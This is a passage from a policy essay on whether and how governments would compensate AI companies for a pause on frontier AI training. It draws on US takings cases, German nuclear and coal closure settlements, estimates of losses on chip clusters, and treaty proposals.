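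In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat the ban as an automatic taking, according to ELR's summary. An owner cannot treat the years of a ban as a separate piece of property that the government has taken entirely, because the land keeps some value throughout and its value recovers when the ban ends. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a six-to-three majority, warned that paying for every delay would make ordinary government too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions, according to the California Planning & Development Report.

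Courts must instead weigh all the circumstances under the Penn Central test, which dates from 1978. They consider the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. According to the law firm Farrell Fritz, the Court thought that bans of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it accepted the 32-month ban in this case. The California newsletter says the Penn Central test almost always favours the government.

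Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed. In an extract from his dissent, *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III* (2002), he argued that ordinary planning delays would not require compensation anyway, because property owners have always held land subject to such limits. He therefore saw no need for a general exception for temporary bans. Dumas, in *Supreme Court Reaffirms the Importance of Land-Use Planning*, calls the result somewhat surprising given the Court's earlier cases, and lawyers debated it hotly. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) welcomed it as a major blow to property rights advocates.

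Under the 1987 First English ruling, once a court has found that a ban was a taking, the government must pay for the time the ban was in force, even if it has since lifted the ban. A government that ended an AI pause early would therefore still have to pay for the time the pause was in force. But the company would first have to win under the Penn Central test.

The reasoning about land fits chips badly, because land is still there when a ban ends, while the chips are by then three years old. A plot of land that becomes usable 32 months late loses about 18% of its value at a discount rate of 7.5%, assuming that land prices stay the same. In the example above, how much the difference between land and chips matters depends on how far the chips can be reused.

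| Property and restriction | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| Land, no building for 32 months | 18% |
| Cluster, two years without training, prices unchanged | 15% |
| Cluster, two years without training, prices halved | 38% |
| Cluster, two years idle | 54% |

A company that can reuse its cluster at stable prices is no worse off than an owner of land at Lake Tahoe, and it keeps some use of its property throughout. Its case becomes much stronger if prices collapse or if the government also forbids it to run existing models. The warnings and voluntary pauses of 2026 would weaken companies' claims about their expectations under the Penn Central test, as they would in Germany. The character of the ban would also help the government, because the ban prevents a danger and gives the government nothing for its own use.

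### Trade secrets and unbuilt data centres

Lawyers have so far focused more on rules that make AI companies disclose information. The closest analysis is Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided that trade secrets are property protected by the Takings Clause. AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets, because copyright probably does not cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and patents rarely fit. A trade secret also loses all its legal value once it is public. Musser thinks this makes AI companies unusually likely to sue.

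In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such broad statements would reveal any secrets, and xAI appealed. A court could rule differently on a law that required more detailed disclosure.

A training ban leaves a company's weights and methods secret, and the government may owe nothing for it. But if the same law made companies publish their training records so that everyone could check they had stopped, the publication could be a taking even if the ban was not. Confidential inspections would carry less risk of this. Musser suggests that the law should at least avoid promising secrecy that officials may later have to break, though some scholars doubt that this is enough to defeat a takings claim.

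Musser also lists exceptions that could help a government, such as emergencies and the protection of public health, but warns that courts have decided few cases of this kind. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines two other proposals, licences for models and secrecy for AI research, mainly under free speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. A pause could therefore also face challenges unrelated to compensation.

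Disputes over data centres may produce the first rulings on a halt in the AI industry. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) describes how local governments across the United States have temporarily banned new data centres, often while they write permanent rules. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* applies the Lake Tahoe ruling to these bans and concludes that courts would have to decide each case on its facts.

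On 12 May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, voted three to two for a moratorium, and a developer sued. According to *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the developer had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on rights to buy more than 800 acres for a 1,235-megawatt data centre. It sought $100 million (K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026)). Within weeks the county withdrew the moratorium and adopted a new approval procedure (K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026)), so no court decided whether the moratorium was a taking.

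The larger sum in the Texas case is about a hundred times the smaller. Under the German tests, compensation would start from the smaller sum, and only if the law had encouraged the developer to spend it. The rest of the larger sum is presumably the value of an unbuilt data centre. The threat of the larger claim may still have worked, because a small county cannot easily risk $100 million in court. A national government can take that risk, but it would face many such claims at once.

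A government could reduce the risk of a court striking down an AI pause by writing a procedure for claiming compensation into the law. Musser notes that an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law on tobacco formulas because it gave companies no way to claim compensation. The Supreme Court had earlier accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes over the value of trade secrets to arbitrators first. An AI pause with a similar procedure would be more likely to stay in force while companies argue over compensation. To avoid Germany's 2018 mistake, the law would also have to define what companies should be compensated for.

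## Where the comparison with a global AI pause breaks down

A single country that halts AI training on its own territory can use most of the German tests. A pause among many countries would involve far more money and hardware that ages within a few years, and it would stop companies from building products that no market can price in advance. The countries would also have no shared court or budget, which is the hardest problem to solve. The size of the sums matters less than it first appears.

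### Spending is not the same as loss

Germany agreed to pay its plant owners nearly €6.8 billion, or about $8 billion at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about ninety times as much in 2026 alone. Their October forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

The way AI companies finance their spending could also spread the damage from a ban beyond the companies themselves. Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus $45 billion in the third quarter, against plus $36 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Technology companies also moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets in under two years, according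 to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks*. Outside lenders therefore carry part of the risk. A government might have to pay to protect those lenders even if it owed the AI companies nothing, whereas neither German settlement was meant to protect lenders.

A company that spends $100 on a data centre loses only part of that money when a government bans training, because it can still run existing models there. In the cluster example above, a two-year ban cost the owner 18% of the purchase price if customers kept paying the same price to use existing models, and 45% if that price halved.

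A rough estimate for the whole industry starts from the $400 billion that technology companies invested in 2025, by Quinn Emanuel's figures, plus about $730 billion for 2026. If half of this equipment trains frontier models, a two-year ban would cause a loss of about $100 billion at steady prices and $250 billion at halved prices. Half is probably too high, because the same companies serve millions of cloud customers. The $100 billion loss would be 13 times what Germany paid its plant owners.

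The American economy is also much bigger than the German one. If it produces about $30 trillion a year, the $100 billion AI loss is 0.33% of annual output. The German settlements came to about 0.17% of an annual output of €4 trillion, so the AI loss is about twice as large relative to the economy. Much of that loss is profit from models that nobody has built, and a German court would probably award nothing for that profit.

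Shareholders could lose far more. Finance.ua reports that the market value of the four companies fell by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results. No government had ordered anything; investors doubted that the spending would pay off. A ban could cause as large a fall, but under the German rulings the state does not owe owners the profits they hoped for, so it would not have to compensate them for the lower share price either.

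### Hardware that ages faster than Germany settles

The nuclear operators waited almost ten years for a settlement, and LEAG waited almost five for Brussels to approve its contract. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *Article VI*, a commentary on a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It. If a company had bought a cluster when LEAG signed its contract and written it off over five years, the cluster would have had almost no book value by the day of the approval.

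If compensation for a two-year AI pause took as long as it did in Germany, the pause would end long before the companies received any money. A company that already spends more cash than it earns might not survive the wait, and that risk could push it to accept a poor offer.

Germany's compensation payments were delayed because parliament botched the 2018 nuclear compensation law and because LEAG's lost profits, which extended into the 2040s, were open to dispute. A short AI pause would not involve profits that far in the future. Late payment also did not hold up the closures. RWE had shut six lignite-fired units, one of them at a briquette works, before it received any compensation.

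Fast ageing also limits what a government can owe. The example cluster has four years of working life left, so its owner could claim for at most four years, however long the pause lasted. This limit matters for proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that allows for a halt of potentially decades.

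The greater difficulty is that nobody can know at the start how long a pause will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. He expects the signatories to raise the limit on computing power in steps, and he would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. At steady prices, the loss on the example cluster is about $0.9 billion if the pause ends after one year and $3.3 billion if it lasts four, so a lump sum like RWE's would be far too high or too low in most cases.

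LEAG's contract handles this better because the state guarantees part of the compensation and calculates the rest from prices as they become known. Some of its details would need to change for an AI pause.

| German device | Use in an AI pause |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed part first | Works. It can cover cancellation fees and lost training rent, which companies can prove with contracts |
| Later review with actual prices | Works, but every three months instead of every year |
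| Two-month deadline for the regulator | Works |
| Data from the last three years of operation | Fails, because many clusters are newer than that |
| Claim ends after two years without a calculated profit | Fails, because the pause may be over by then |
| No payment before outside approval | Works only with a deadline for the approval |

Suppose the government guarantees the example company $500 million for the first year and then reviews the actual loss. If the loss is $1 billion, the government pays another $500 million. If customers rush to use existing models and the loss is only $400 million, the government has overpaid by $100 million because it paid before the loss was known. It can limit such overpayment by setting the guarantee low.

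The drawback of paying by the quarter is that it would give a finance minister a reason unrelated to safety to end a pause early. The state can settle the bill for a permanent closure, but it would have to keep paying for as long as a pause lasted.

### Three years of power prices and none for unbuilt models

German power companies can sell their output, and buy the carbon permits for it, up to three years ahead. Germany relied on this to justify RWE's payment. For the units due to close last, its consultants used futures prices from two weeks in October and November 2022. Germany told the European Commission that RWE could have sold the power and bought the permits at those prices, locking in the profit it was giving up.

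An AI company can't sell the profits of a model it plans to train in 2028. The nearest thing to a power price is the rent for AI chips, but it is hard to observe. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* says listed prices rarely match what large customers pay, because those customers negotiate their own terms. Better price data may be coming. In WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, the head of the data company Silicon Data mentions its chip-price indices and a contract at CME, the Chicago futures exchange.

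If a market in future chip rents grew large enough, a government could copy the RWE method. Suppose the market price for next year's rent is $3 per chip per hour in a week when nobody yet expects a ban, and the actual rent after the ban is $2. The owner of 10,000 rented chips loses $1 × 10,000 × 8,760 hours, or about $88 million a year. The government would have to pick a week before rumours of the ban moved the price. It would also have to decide whether to compensate owners for a fall in rent caused by competitors switching to the same customers, which German law may not require.

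The consultants also had to correct RWE's figures for the closures' effect on power prices. They estimated that without the lignite closures, power would have been 1.7% cheaper in 2023 and 3.2% cheaper in 2026, using numbers from studies of two nuclear plants. A training ban could change the price of running AI models by a quarter or a half, and there is no earlier ban from which to estimate the effect.

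Germany left unknowable profits out of its compensation, as it did for RWE's plants after 2026. A government could also leave out profits from unbuilt AI models and pay only for measurable losses.

The companies would have a serious objection to this, because the scheme would pay nothing for their chance of future profits. If a company has a 5% chance of building a model that earns $500 billion, that chance is worth $25 billion. No court is likely to award that much, but a company that believes it has that chance won't sign a waiver for the price of its cancelled chip orders. RWE's waiver cost less because its plants were old and had few profitable years left.

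### No common budget, court or checker

Germany paid RWE from one federal budget, under a law that one parliament had passed. The Constitutional Court had already explained what nuclear owners could claim, and the European Commission held back the lignite money until it was satisfied that the sum was not too high.

States that agree on an AI pause have none of this unless they create it. Scher and colleagues would put a council of the United States and China in charge. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Council members would fund the regular budget through fixed contributions. Each country would then restrict its own companies under its own laws, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the chemical weapons ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could gather American AI chips in monitored sites by using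 its power to take private property and pay compensation. Large data centres could stay in private hands.

National laws would treat similar owners differently. A company with clusters in Texas and Frankfurt might be compensated for the German one but not the American one. The German court objected when a law burdened some competitors much more than others without good reason, but no court could hear that complaint about a difference between two countries' laws. The rules are also less settled outside Germany. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum on the TikTok ban, finds little US case law on whether the government must pay for bans or forced sales.

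Nobody would check for overpayment either. A government could pay its AI companies $50 billion for a $20 billion loss, and they could spend the difference on chips and buildings to use when the pause ends. Finke already expects developers to prepare for this. Within the EU, the Commission is meant to prevent this kind of advantage. A pause agreement would need a substitute, such as a duty to publish every payment and how the government calculated it.

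For the companies' own claims, however, the German case is a closer comparison, even though the pause would be global. The four biggest spenders are American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic, so one government, one budget and one supreme court would deal with most of the money. But the United States has no outside body to check the compensation.

A bigger difference is that a pause agreement may not last. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties Finke examined sets out the conditions for ending the treaty. They mainly regulate how a single state may leave. He assumes that the great powers would comply mostly to protect their reputations. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, according to Semafor. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, a defence of that plan, rates a breakdown of the deal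 as a bigger risk than secret AI projects.

RWE could accept a fixed sum and give up its right to sue because it trusted that the law would stand and the state would pay until 2029. An AI company that expects the deal to collapse within a year has much less reason to give up its claims. The government should also not pay in advance for years when the pause may no longer be in force, which is another reason to pay quarterly.

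### Payments between governments

Some countries would lose more from a pause than others. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's AI chips and would suffer if demand fell. The German closures offer two rough models for compensating such a country.

German taxpayers paid €1.4 billion to Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, after the company had taken Germany to a tribunal that neither government controlled. But Germany was paying for its own decision about plants on its own soil, and it did not need Sweden's agreement to close them. The tribunal never ruled, and the treaty behind the case protects only investments in energy. The case is therefore mainly useful for the narrower question of what a country owes when it orders a foreign-owned data centre to stop training AI models.

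The federal aid to the coal states is closer in purpose to compensating countries for an AI pause. The federal government promised money to state governments whose regions would lose from its policy, and those governments asked for it before they agreed to a date. A country with chip factories might bargain over a pause in much the same way.

Brandenburg cannot leave Germany, and it could not have kept its coal plants running against a federal law. Under Finke's recommendation, a state could leave an AI agreement after four months, and it would keep any railway or university that others had paid for. Paying out aid as slowly as Germany did would therefore be an advantage in an AI agreement. Germany had paid only 5.5% of the regional money by the end of 2024, and a country with 94.5% of its aid still to come has a good reason to stay.

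The published proposals mostly offer something other than cash. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the right to use nuclear power as a kind of compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting new data centres in the United States and China but letting other countries build more.

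Payment in kind avoids the need to calculate a loss. Access to someone else's computers is also easy to switch off if a country leaves the agreement. Permission to build data centres is riskier, because a country that left would keep the computing power.

Offering compensation for a pause, in cash or in kind, could encourage countries to threaten to build frontier AI so that others would compensate them for not doing so. German states could not create a coal industry to qualify for aid. A pause agreement could reduce the problem by basing compensation only on the chips and factories that a country had on a date before the talks began.

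### Should anyone pay companies to stop?

RWE told the European Commission that it would not have agreed to close its plants early without compensation and would have challenged a closure order in court. It also argued that other energy companies needed to know the closing dates to plan their own investments, and that years of lawsuits would have left those dates uncertain.

Avoiding lawsuits would be worth more in an AI pause than it was in the coal exit. If a court had suspended the coal closures for a year, Germany would have emitted more CO2 and then closed the plants. But companies could use a year's suspension of a training ban to finish the models the government wanted to prevent, and nobody could undo that. Payments can also buy cooperation. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to register every large group of AI chips, which would be much easier if owners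 had to register to be paid.

The energy supplier Green Planet Energy and the European Environmental Bureau both told the European Commission that the lignite payments broke the principle of EU law that the polluter should pay. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a stronger claim about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as saying that the work of millions of people has "essentially been stolen by some of the wealthiest people in the world", and he says the wealth from AI should benefit everyone. On that view, the companies owe the public money, and it would be absurd to pay them to stop.

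Even if Sanders is right, the companies owe the writers, artists and others whose work they used, and refusing to compensate someone for a data centre does not repay them. The polluter argument is stronger, because the German court also considered whether owners were responsible for the danger. It applies most strongly to the companies that trained the models, and less to a landlord who built a data centre and rented it out or a supplier with a cancelled order.

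AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that Washington should make clear that it will not rescue the industry. The paper is about a financial crash, but compensation for a pause could also serve as a bailout. AI companies that were already in financial trouble might welcome a ban if they were compensated for it. Two local German energy companies made a similar complaint about lignite, claiming that owners kept plants open because they were waiting for compensation.

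Similarly, a company has less reason to hold back from buying chips before a ban if it expects the state to cover half of its loss on any that the ban makes less useful. An AI law could prevent this with a cut-off date like the one the German court set for investments in reactors.

A company can claim little compensation if a pause does it no harm. Continuations argues that a negotiated slowdown would leave every AI company better off, since each keeps investing because its rivals do, although customers cannot yet make full use of existing models. Amazon's figures give this some support. In the third quarter it invested $75.8 billion and its free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion. If it had invested half as much, all else equal, its free cash flow would have been $4.4 billion.

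The argument works best for a company in the middle of the field. The leader would give up an advantage it had paid for, and a builder with a half-finished data centre would save nothing if customers stopped ordering. Continuations also concedes that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, though it considers an early fall better than a later crash.

If a government announced that it would pay for pauses, a company with doubts about a model would have a reason to keep training until the payments began, instead of pausing at its own expense, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.
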